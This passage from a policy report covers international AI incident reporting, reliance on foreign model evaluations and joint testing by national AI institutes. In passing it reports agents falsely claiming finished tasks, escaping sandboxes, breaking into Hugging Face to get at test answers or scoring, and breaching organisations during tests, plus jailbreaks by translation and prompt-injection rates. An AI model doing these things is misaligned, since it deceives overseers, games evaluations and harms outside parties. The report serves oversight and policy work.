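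The reporting duty would probably cover "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents. Read literally, this could include an agent that falsely claims to have finished a task, so the bill will need some test of seriousness. Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that the length of the reporting period is undecided. It also says companies would inform "affected parties", but it is unclear whether they must also tell the planned AI safety regulator.

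The regulator could impose significant penalties, and officials are considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct. Companies that report on time are expected to receive some protection. OpenAI is unlikely to face any penalty for the Medicare breach.

### How few countries require a report

A law like this would put Australia ahead of nearly every host country. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions across their twenty jurisdictions that require or recommend some form of report on serious incidents. Nineteen of the 27 state no consequence for failing to report. Eight jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, have no such provision.

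Only nine of the provisions concern the company that built the model. Three of these are binding and in force, all of them EU law. The survey found no binding reporting duty for developers outside the EU, though its sample did not include California's law. A developer could therefore have a serious incident in any of the non-EU countries surveyed without having to report it to that country's government under its AI rules.

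Schwab and colleagues also criticise the EU's main reporting duty. Because Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" and sets no number of days, they argue that there is no point at which a developer breaches it. This goes too far, because a regulator could reasonably call a month of silence undue delay, although a breach of a fixed deadline would be much easier to prove in court.

Elsewhere, governments often rely on reporting systems built for other purposes. India handles some AI incidents through its national cyber-response team, which requires notice within six hours. Korea's guidance on reporting AI incidents that might threaten the financial system is voluntary and applies only to financial companies. Systems built for other purposes also keep their original criteria for which incidents to report. The Medicare breach exposed no patient records and interrupted no service, so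 rules on personal data or outages could have missed it.

### Near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. Under the new American guidance, a control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and a control incident does not require outside harm. An agent that escaped its sandbox but caused no harm would therefore be a near miss under the paper's definition and a control incident under the guidance. Governments would have to resolve this difference before exchanging counts of near misses.

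None of the twenty jurisdictions Schwab covers imposes a binding duty to report near misses. The EU Code indirectly calls for a report when a developer has reason to think that a near miss undermines its case for the model's safety, but the developer makes that judgement itself.

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, better ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it, and rules on what data developers must preserve. Developers would have to plan repairs, and governments would check that developers carried them out and would share the lessons with other companies. GovAI also suggests testing a safe harbour, which would protect companies from some penalties if they reported early and candidly.

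### The risk of too many reports

The main objection to a wide trigger is volume. Suppose that OpenAI had copied twenty host governments on each of the 100 or more notices it has sent about its agents. They would have received at least:

100 × 20 = 2,000 documents.

Most of these would concern an organisation in some other country. A flood of minor reports could bury the one that mattered.

Several proposals would reduce the load. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers report most events periodically, in anonymous and combined form, and send rapid notices only for the most severe. A developer dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice first and the full account later. Host countries could divide reports similarly. The affected country would get an immediate notice, and the others would get a quarterly summary and ask for details where they saw a pattern. Somebody still has to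 sort the reports, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the choices California must make early as it puts SB 53 into practice.

Aviation shows that a very large number of near-miss reports can be manageable. NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976, and now receives around 100,000 a year. NASA cannot punish anyone, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for accidental violations that a pilot reports within ten days. Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI, because there are so few frontier developers that officials could easily guess which one had sent a report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, and treats whether reports should go to a regulator or a non-regulatory agency as one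 of the main design questions.

Companies also have reasons to stay silent. Hoefer warns that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports easier to file. India has planned its national incident database without penalties, to encourage disclosure. A safe harbour should cover what a prompt report reveals but leave penalties for late reports in place. Otherwise, a company could hide an incident for months and still be protected, which would make the deadline meaningless.

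When a company knows about an incident and keeps quiet, its staff can sometimes report it. The AI Office has opened an anonymous channel for engineers, contractors and other insiders, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). In the Medicare case, an insider could have used a similar Australian channel in the weeks between OpenAI recording the breach and sending its email.

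Officials can also miss a common cause when companies report incidents separately. Within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during tests. An official who read only one company's reports would have missed the pattern, and Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a body responsible for combining reports across developers. Incidents involving many agents are also difficult to count. The attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents could count as one incident or as hundreds. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI systems for assuming that one system causes each incident.

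Independent investigations cost more than reports, but a few good ones may teach governments more than many summaries would. According to early accounts, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test, but METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be figuring out how the test's scoring system worked. A developer that believed the first account might only hide its answers better, which would not stop agents from attacking the scoring system. METR could investigate only because OpenAI agreed, and GovAI notes that the limited scope of such voluntary inquiries left important questions open. Host governments can withhold lessons too, as Australia did when it published the recommendations of its rapid review but not the findings.

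## When a host can rely on the home country's evaluation

A host that receives a model report still has to decide how far to trust its tests. Repeating them takes specialists, computing power and weeks of access to the model, and few governments have all of these. The World Internet Conference found that most of the 24 countries it reviewed had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Almost every host will therefore rely at least partly on someone else's testing.

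### Four degrees of reliance

Suppose a US government institute has tested a model's hacking ability and Australia has a copy of the results. Australian officials could treat the results as evidence, alongside the developer's report and local complaints, and reach their own conclusion. Australia's own requirements stay in force, so this is not recognition.

Australian regulators could go further and accept the test results. They would then rely on the measurements instead of repeating them, but would still decide whether the risk was acceptable in Australia. If Australia accepted compliance with American law as equivalent to compliance with its own, it would give up that decision too, because a developer that met the American rule would automatically have met the Australian one. Under a mutual recognition treaty, the two governments would promise to accept each other's approvals, and Australia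 could not simply change its mind.

| Degree of reliance | What the host gives up | How the host withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the evaluation as evidence | Only the time its officials spend reading | Gives the evaluation less weight; no legal step |
| Accepting the test results | Its own measurement of the model | Runs or commissions its own tests |
| Accepting foreign compliance as equivalent | Its own standard, and perhaps its own copy of the filing | Revokes the decision that the foreign rule is equivalent |
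| Mutual recognition by treaty | The freedom to refuse an approval that meets the treaty's terms | Uses a safety exception, or suspends or ends the treaty, usually after giving notice |

The right to withdraw is of little use to a host that can no longer run its own tests. If a government stops testing because it accepts foreign results, its testers will find other jobs, and it may have nobody to run the tests if it later stops trusting those results.

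### California's clause on federal incident reports

American law already has a rule that lets one government accept a filing made to another. Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, the part of SB 53 on incident reports, lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow instead of the state's own reporting rules. Under the text reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, the federal document's standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and the document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal document does not have to require any report to California.

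A developer must first declare to the Office that it will use the federal route. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's incident rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard. This lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or the Office revokes the designation, which the Office must do if the federal document no longer meets the conditions. The clause covers only incident reports, so the developer must still meet California's requirements for a safety framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries.

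California can still punish a developer that chooses the federal route and then breaks the federal standard, because doing so violates California law even if the federal government takes no action. The clause also covers guidance documents, so a developer could make voluntary federal guidance binding on itself in California by choosing to follow it. A host country could copy this part of the clause and fine a developer for breaking a foreign rule that the developer had offered to follow.

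However, the state may not get the information, because the clause does not require a federal agency to share its reports with California. State officials might first hear of an incident from the news. The Office's first annual summary of incidents, due on 1 January 2027 according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, will cover only incidents the Office has reviewed. A host that wants to act on reports should therefore accept a foreign filing only if it also gets a copy.

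Deciding what is "substantially equivalent" can be difficult even for laws with a common origin. California and New York share a definition of a critical safety incident, but New York's deadline is shorter. The reporting period in New York can also start as soon as a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). A federal rule worded like New York's would easily qualify in California, but one worded like California's would fall short in New York if New York applied the same test.

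The comparison is harder when a rule is stricter in one respect and looser in another. The White House's October demand for immediate reports sets a shorter deadline than California's rule but largely doesn't define what triggers a report. California's definition includes a death that results from the theft of a model's weights, but the federal guidance on control incidents would not cover it because that guidance concerns what agents do. SB 53 does not specify how the Office should weigh a shorter deadline against a missing category of incident.

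California does not appear to have used the clause. In May 2026, Cal OES's page on SB 53, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, directed developers to the state's own portal and mentioned no federal alternative. Relations have worsened since. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026), Gavin Newsom accused the federal government of a "reckless failure" to create meaningful oversight. The accompanying recommendations would expand incident reporting, require independent testing from training through to deployment, and let the state order an emergency shutdown. If California widens its incident duty, any federal document will have to cover more to qualify, and one that qualified under the old duty could lose its status.

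### How American and European regulators approve each other's aircraft

SB 53's clause covers only incident reporting. Aviation regulators go much further by relying on each other's technical judgement of a product. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have worked under a bilateral safety agreement since May 2011. The manufacturer's home authority certifies the design, and the importing authority then decides whether to approve it too, a step called validation. An annex to the agreement, published by the FAA, requires the importing authority to base its validation "to the maximum extent practicable" on the home authority's evaluations, tests and inspections.

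EASA's *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement* describes different routes to approval. Under acceptance, the home authority's approval is valid abroad without any action by the importing authority. Under streamlined validation, the importing authority issues its own approval without a technical review. Under technical validation, the importing authority's engineers examine parts of the design themselves.

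How far aviation regulators rely on each other's evaluations depends largely on risk. Sofema Aviation Services (2026), a training company, lists the triggers for EASA to review an American-approved aircraft modification, including new or novel features, changes in noise or emissions, and changes to the aircraft's airworthiness limitations. In a joint statement published by the FAA, the two authorities agreed to rely on each other more for lower-risk projects so that they could concentrate on innovative and higher-risk ones.

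The arrangement needs regular upkeep. The procedures for applying it are in their seventh revision, and the latest amended version took effect on 10 June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Both authorities approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had a new flight-control system that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The system played a central part in two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. An international panel convened by the FAA reported in October 2019 that the certification documents submitted to the FAA did not evaluate the system as a complete function. An authority abroad that relied on the FAA's work was therefore relying on a regulator that had not received a complete evaluation of the system.

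EASA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did, without having to leave the agreement. It issued the directive under its own emergency powers in EU law, and later replaced it with *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 (MAX) Aeroplanes* (2021). The 2021 directive binds foreign organisations that hold an EASA certificate, so EASA could impose requirements on companies outside Europe through a certificate they needed from it.

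EASA then set four conditions for the aircraft's return, according to AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX*. Investigators had to understand both accidents sufficiently, EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes and make them mandatory, crews had to receive adequate training, and EASA had to complete an independent review of the design. EASA (2020) put the effort at around 20 experts over around 20 months. If they had all worked on it full time, the total would be:

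20 × 20 = 400 months, or more than 33 years of one expert's work.

The FAA cleared the MAX in November 2020 and EASA followed ten weeks later. Patrick Ky, EASA's executive director, stressed that the agency had run its own flight tests and simulator trials, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). At EASA's insistence, Boeing also agreed to make further improvements once the aircraft was back in service. EASA published its findings in the *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), which a smaller country's regulator could read as a second opinion on the FAA's work.

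Ky told the European Parliament that the 2011 agreement had steadily reduced EASA's involvement in projects the FAA had approved, and that EASA would now be more independent. The two authorities kept the agreement, and they still accept many low-risk approvals without review. EASA could tighten its scrutiny because it still had its own engineers and pilots. A regulator that had accepted American certificates for years without keeping such staff could have grounded the MAX, but it would have had no sound way to decide when to let it fly again.

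### What a host should check before relying on an AI evaluation

No American agency certifies frontier models, so a host has no federal approval to validate the way EASA validates the FAA's aircraft approvals. For now, a host's main choice is whether to treat American test results as evidence or accept them in place of its own tests. Accepting them makes sense only if the host can answer several questions about how the evaluator worked.

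It needs to know whether the tests are comparable with those it would have run. Suppose that a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10 percent of attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 10 percent. If another evaluator allows ten independent attempts and counts any success, the expected rate is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65 percent.

The same model looks fairly safe in one evaluation and dangerous in the other, and no common standard prevents this. In its comments on a proposed federal framework for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that there are no agreed ways to evaluate cyber capability, loss of control, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability. The framework would leave CAISI, the US national institute, to develop them later with the companies whose models it evaluates. Until methods converge,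 a host needs to know the test conditions before comparing scores.

The evaluator must also have tested the model that people in the host country use. Results from a test with the safeguards on don't apply to a version that a local cloud company sells with different filters. The host therefore needs the version number and a description of the safeguards for each test, and should check both against the product on sale.

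California's new rules for AI auditors include a definition of independence that a host could use. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not take on an audit if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. The rules cover audits of compliance with state law and do not require developers to commission them.

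An evaluator's independence from the developer is not enough if the evaluator answers to a home government that wants its companies to win. Ky said EASA's review had been independent of both Boeing and the FAA, and free of economic or political pressure. A host should ask who could have delayed or softened an unwelcome result.

The host can check the answers to all of these questions if it has access to the underlying evidence, such as test transcripts. It also needs to know what the home evaluator never received, as the panel's finding about the MAX shows.

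An evaluation can also go out of date. An earlier result may no longer hold if the developer adds tools, trains the model further or loosens a filter. Aviation regulators require a new review after certain changes, but this depends on the manufacturer describing the change honestly. Boeing had the 737 MAX certified as a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first approved in 1967, and an AI developer could similarly call a substantially different model a minor update. The host should list the changes after which it will stop relying on the home country's evaluation, such as further training beyond a set amount of compute, and require developers to notify it before making them.

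If an evaluation fails one of these checks, the host can still rely on it to a lesser degree. A score without transcripts is a poor substitute for the host's own test, but officials can use it to decide which test to run first.

### A home evaluation that misses a local language

Even a sound home evaluation can miss a risk that matters mainly to the host. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data. By trying several of these languages for each request, they got GPT-4 to comply with 79 percent of the requests, compared with less than 1 percent in English. Developers have improved their safeguards since then, but a home evaluator still has little reason to test every language.

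In a hypothetical case, an American institute sends a model 500 requests for help with fraud and violence, all in English, and the model complies with 5 of them, or 1 percent. The developer's transparency report, which must list supported languages under SB 53, includes Swahili. Kenya accepts the American result, although nobody has tested the safeguards in Swahili.

Kenyan officials later ask native speakers to translate 200 of the requests and send them to the product on sale in Nairobi. The model complies with 24:

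24 ÷ 200 = 0.12, or 12 percent.

With a sample of this size, the true rate probably lies between about 7 and 17 percent, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The American test was sound for English, but Kenya mistakenly treated it as a test of the safeguards its own people would meet.

The rest of the evaluation may still hold. If the institute also measured the model's hacking ability with its safeguards removed, that finding applies in Kenya, because the model is the same there. Kenya could reasonably accept the capability results, which take more work to produce, and run the safeguard tests itself. Checking 200 answers from those tests would take a reviewer about 33 hours at ten minutes each.

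A Swahili test would also give Kenya findings to exchange. The developer and the American institute would learn of a weakness that an attacker anywhere could exploit with translation software.

### Saved effort, shared errors and lenient homes

The first argument for recognizing the home country's evaluation is the cost of repeating it. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) argues that American states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, who have more resources and access to classified systems. Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and OpenAI would benefit from answering to fewer regulators. But his point about expertise applies more strongly to small countries than to California. He also wants federal legislation to become the basis of an international framework led by the United States, which would leave most hosts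 relying on American tests.

The possible savings are large. Suppose that a full evaluation takes five specialists 20 working days, or 100 days of work in total. Twenty countries that each ran their own would spend 2,000 days. If one country did the full evaluation and the other nineteen spent five days each checking it, the total would be:

100 + (19 × 5) = 195 days.

The developer would also have to give only one group of testers deep access to its model, which lowers the risk of a leak.

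The main danger is that everyone then makes the same mistake. If the single evaluator has a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous capability, there is a 10 percent chance that all twenty countries miss it. With two evaluators who make their errors independently, the chance that both miss it is:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 percent.

Two full evaluations and eighteen short checks would take 290 days, far less than 2,000. In practice, evaluators borrow each other's methods, so their errors overlap and the benefit is smaller than calculated. Even so, a few capable evaluators are better than one or twenty by this arithmetic, and hosts have a reason to pay for a second opinion from an institute that designs its own tests. Institutes that test a model together also save effort, but they are more likely to miss the same problems.

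The effect on developers' choice of home country is more disputed. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a report from a Montreal research centre with funding from Google's philanthropic arm, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) expect consistent rules across countries to ease trade, help new companies enter the market and discourage "regulatory venue shopping". This is plausible if the rules become alike, since a company gains nothing by moving between identical regimes. If the rules still differ and hosts accept whichever set a developer has met, recognition instead rewards developers for choosing the country with the easiest rules.

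A frontier developer can't easily move its researchers and data centres to a lenient country, but it may be able to choose which subsidiary releases a model or which government's evaluation to send abroad. The Partnership on AI warned in 2024 that efforts to align countries' rules could lead to a lowest common denominator.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 sets no minimum for what a developer promises. The campaign group reads the law as allowing a developer to state that it does essentially nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant, and to drop a promise by publishing a new policy. A host that treated compliance with SB 53 as equivalent to compliance with its own law would therefore gain little assurance about any particular model.

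Recognition is easier to defend for procedures. CSIS found that American state laws, the EU's rules and the main voluntary schemes all expect developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce risks. Because these expectations overlap, a host could accept a framework written for another country and still decide which models and dangers its own rules cover. It could also limit developers' ability to choose a lenient home country by naming the institutes whose test results it accepts, without certifying any country's whole legal regime.

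## Joint testing and information sharing between national AI institutes

A host that accepts test results from foreign institutes depends on what developers let those institutes see and what the institutes are allowed to share. Most institutes have no legal right to see an unreleased model, so they can test one only if its developer agrees. In 2026 the UK, which set up the first such institute, found that its access might also depend on the US government.

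### From access agreement to published result

An institute's work on an unreleased model starts with an access agreement. The US institute, CAISI, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), these cover testing before and after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

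The testers then decide what they want to learn and choose tests that bear on it. They set the conditions, such as how much text the model may produce, and the rules for scoring its answers. Next they carry out elicitation, trying different prompts and tools until the model performs about as well as it can, because a dangerous model could otherwise look safe. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) has separate steps for running an evaluation and for debugging it. An institute short of time can begin with quick tests and go deeper only if they show something, as France's institute recommends in a paper summarised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

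Some tests have to stay secret because a model trained on the questions will score higher than its abilities justify. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US institute and kept out of circulation for this reason. Secrecy also makes tests harder to share with allies.

An institute that tests a model tells the developer what it found, ideally while there is still time to fix any problems. In 2024 the UK and US institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They published their reports after the launches, and neither institute had the power to stop a launch.

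According to UK AISI, Canada's institute wants evaluators to disclose a test's purpose and method but withhold hazardous datasets and details of successful attacks on safeguards. The White House has been more secretive. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August 2026.

### The UK institute, CAISI and the AI Office

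CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits an executive order that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The institute's legal position is still very different from the AI Office's.

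| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Part of a government department, with no statute of its own | Part of the standards agency NIST; no statute makes developers submit models | Supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements, including before release | Voluntary agreements, before and after release | Can request access under Article 92; receives model reports under the Code |
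| If a developer refuses | No power to compel it | No power to compel it | The Commission can fine the developer |
| If a model is dangerous | Can warn the developer and ministers | Can warn the developer and other agencies | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall |

The AI Office has the strongest powers, but the UK and US institutes can test a model before release, when the Office may not yet have the developer's report on it.

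CAISI is close to the developers but small. *Check Before Launch*, a memo by Sexton (2026) for the think tank Third Way, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and argues that it needs at least $100 million a year to vet models systematically. The memo also shows that the officials who can restrict a model may not be the ones who test it. In June 2026 the US government issued an export control order that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. By Sexton's account, another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations.

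The UK institute's lack of power is typical. Schwab and colleagues found that almost no evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had been given the power to act on its findings. The AI Office is the clearest exception. If a body without that power found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it would have to persuade the developer to respond, or find a regulator or minister who could act.

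### Who could test the leading models of 2026

CAISI now has agreements with five of the leading American developers. The UK's position is less secure. In September 2026, its institute wrote in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The same month, the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete.

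In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He did not name every model, so it is unclear whether they include Mythos 5.1. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

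If the September letter was accurate, the AI Office and the institutes of Japan, Korea, Canada and Australia had no access to Mythos 5.1 at that time either. A host without access therefore could not turn to another host for information, and its only possible government source was the United States.

A country with access to a model can help an ally that lacks it. Suppose the UK has tested an unreleased model and New Zealand has not. The UK can share its methods freely, and it already publishes much of its testing software. It can also pass on general lessons, such as a new way that agents escape from test environments. Scores and transcripts are harder to share because the access agreement may treat them as the developer's confidential information.

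Without that evidence, New Zealand might learn only that British officials are worried. That could justify a phone call to the developer, but it would be a weak basis for telling banks to stop using the model. This problem is best solved before testing, when the UK could ask the developer to accept a clause allowing it to share results with named governments.

Even limited information from another institute becomes more useful once the model is on sale. If the UK ran 200 tasks and told New Zealand which 12 gave worrying results, New Zealand could buy ordinary access and test those 12 first, though only with the model's safeguards on.

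### The international network

The institutes already have a forum for comparing methods. *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Government of Canada, 2024) reproduces the mission statement of the network, which ten members launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China, the main home of frontier developers besides the US, is not a member.

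After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says that the new focus reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and that the UK has become Network Coordinator. The members dropped the word "safety" from the network's name, as the British and American institutes had from theirs earlier that year.

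Members have since focused on common methods. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated testing. A fuller best-practice document followed in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul. It is meant to make results from different evaluators easier to compare, which would help host countries interpret them. The network's three joint exercises show how much work it takes to make results comparable.

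| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore; US alone for the language test |
| Second, early 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Harmful requests and attacks on safeguards in ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia also ran one language each |
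| Third, published July 2025 | Two unnamed models as agents; two more for cyber tasks | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; 119 hacking tasks | Singapore for fraud and leaks; UK, AI Office and Australia for hacking |

The first two exercises and the hacking tests used models whose weights anyone could download, so the institutes did not need a developer's permission. A host that wants to judge a foreign evaluator can compare results on such a model, even if no developer will give the host early access to a new model.

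### One model, different scores

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the clearest case of institutes getting different results from the same model. On the mathematics test, the Singapore, UK and US institutes all showed Llama eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same examples, but Singapore's first score was 89.9 percent and the US's was 96.4 percent. The UK's was 94.8 percent.

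The teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the limit on the length of the model's answers and the way the software picked out the final answer. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent:

96.2 − 89.9 = 6.3 percentage points.

That difference came entirely from the test set-up. A government that saw only the three scores might have concluded that the institutes had tested different versions of the model.

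The reading test produced a wider gap, and this time a bug was not the cause. The measure, called F1, combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. The US scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. The American team had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the others gave basic ones. Each score can be useful, but the highest is the most relevant to an official worried about a skilled attacker, because the attacker will also refine the instructions.

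The second exercise also produced disagreements about what counts as a safe answer. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attacks on safeguards. A separate AI model judged the answers, and people then checked its verdicts. According to the human reviewers, one tested model gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time on average and the other 73.7 percent. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English.

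The averages hide larger differences. In Japan's own test of prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to override the model's instructions with text, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English.

The AI judge was also too lenient. In a Japanese sample of 400 answers from one model, people found 81 unacceptable, and the judge had passed 40 of them:

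40 ÷ 81 ≈ 0.49, or 49 percent.

For the other model, the judge passed 19 of 30. The Japanese team considered the judge promising for screening because it never rejected an answer that people had accepted. It can save reviewers some time but cannot replace them, because it misses half of the bad answers.

Human reviewers also disagreed. When asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright enforcement, a model gave similar answers in English and French. The English-speaking reviewer thought the answer was too vague to act on, while the French-speaking reviewer thought it was detailed enough to be harmful. The Canadian team had prompts translated for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers under Canadian law. As a result, one request for a poem by T. S. Eliot no longer tested for piracy, because the copyright on his work had expired in Canada. Even so, Vij and colleagues attribute more than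 80 percent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

### When the test itself is faulty

Testing agents gave the institutes more sources of error. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that the two agents in the fraud and data-leak tests passed about 46 and 23 percent of tasks on average. These rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because agents also failed if they refused a harmless task or, in some tasks, could not use their tools.

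An agent could also look safe because it was incompetent. In Farsi, agents often completed only part of a harmful task because they could not use the necessary tools. The Canadian reviewers expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. A host that relies on a good safety result in a local language should therefore repeat the test for each new version of the model.

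For the hacking strand, the UK, the AI Office and Australia first ran the same 119 tasks with common settings, then each varied different settings. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the AI Office helped run these tests, which gave a regulator practice alongside institutes whose main work is testing. The teams found that one task told the agents to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Problems with the test computers caused other failures, and a keyword search found signs of such faults in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's.

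The published report contradicts itself on the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Its detailed results show that Model E did worse as the testers raised the temperature, while Model F was largely unaffected, but its list of key findings reverses the two models. An institute that read only that list would tune the wrong model. Joint work did not prevent the error, but Seah and colleagues published enough detail for a reader to find it.

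### Supervisory colleges in banking

The network compares methods, but a host also needs a regular way to learn what other governments know about a particular developer. Bank supervisors share such information through supervisory colleges. Each college is a standing group in which the home and host supervisors of one international bank share their findings, plan joint work and prepare for a crisis. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 called for a college for every major cross-border bank.

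The home supervisor normally chairs the college. A large college may have a core group for the countries where the bank does most of its business and a wider group that receives less detail. Under the Basel Committee's principles, revised in 2014, members should agree in writing on how they will share and protect information. Members keep their own legal duties, so a host can still restrict the local office if it disagrees with the chair. EU law also requires members to try to reach a joint decision on how much capital a banking group needs. If they have not agreed within four months, each supervisor decides for the part it oversees.

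A college of supervisors cannot make up for a missing home supervisor. Authorities from Luxembourg, Britain and other countries formed a college for BCCI in 1988, three years before regulators closed the bank.

It is uncertain whether governments could agree on an AI version. Schwab and colleagues cite the London think tank Chatham House, which argues that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. The network is one such institution, and the breaches of 2026 may have been a serious enough crisis for a small group of governments to start coordinating.

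### What a college for AI would need

The hardest choice is which authority should lead the college. Under banking practice, it would be the home country's, and CAISI has the closest contact with American developers. But CAISI cannot compel them to share anything, and the reported White House request suggests that American officials may want to keep some models from allies. The UK coordinates the network but has no power over developers. For host countries, the AI Office would be a more dependable chair, since developers that sign the Code must already give it unredacted reports. CAISI could have a permanent seat, and the college could work without it when necessary.

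Membership should depend on a country's exposure to frontier models and its ability to keep secrets. A small core of institutes with secure systems and trained testers could see detailed results. Other host countries would receive conclusions, warnings and anything that concerned their own territory. Members would need a way to suspend a government that leaked information. If only the core received information, countries such as Brazil and India, which are not in the network, would again depend on what their allies chose to tell them.

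Developers would want strict confidentiality terms, partly because a government might pass technical secrets to a domestic competitor. France, for example, has both an institute in the network and a maker of general-purpose models. Members could promise to use the information only for safety and security, and to pass it on only with permission from whoever supplied it. The terms would also have to satisfy Article 78 of the AI Act before the AI Office could share anything confidential. Access agreements with developers would have to allow sharing too, because a pact between governments does not release an institute from its promises to a developer.

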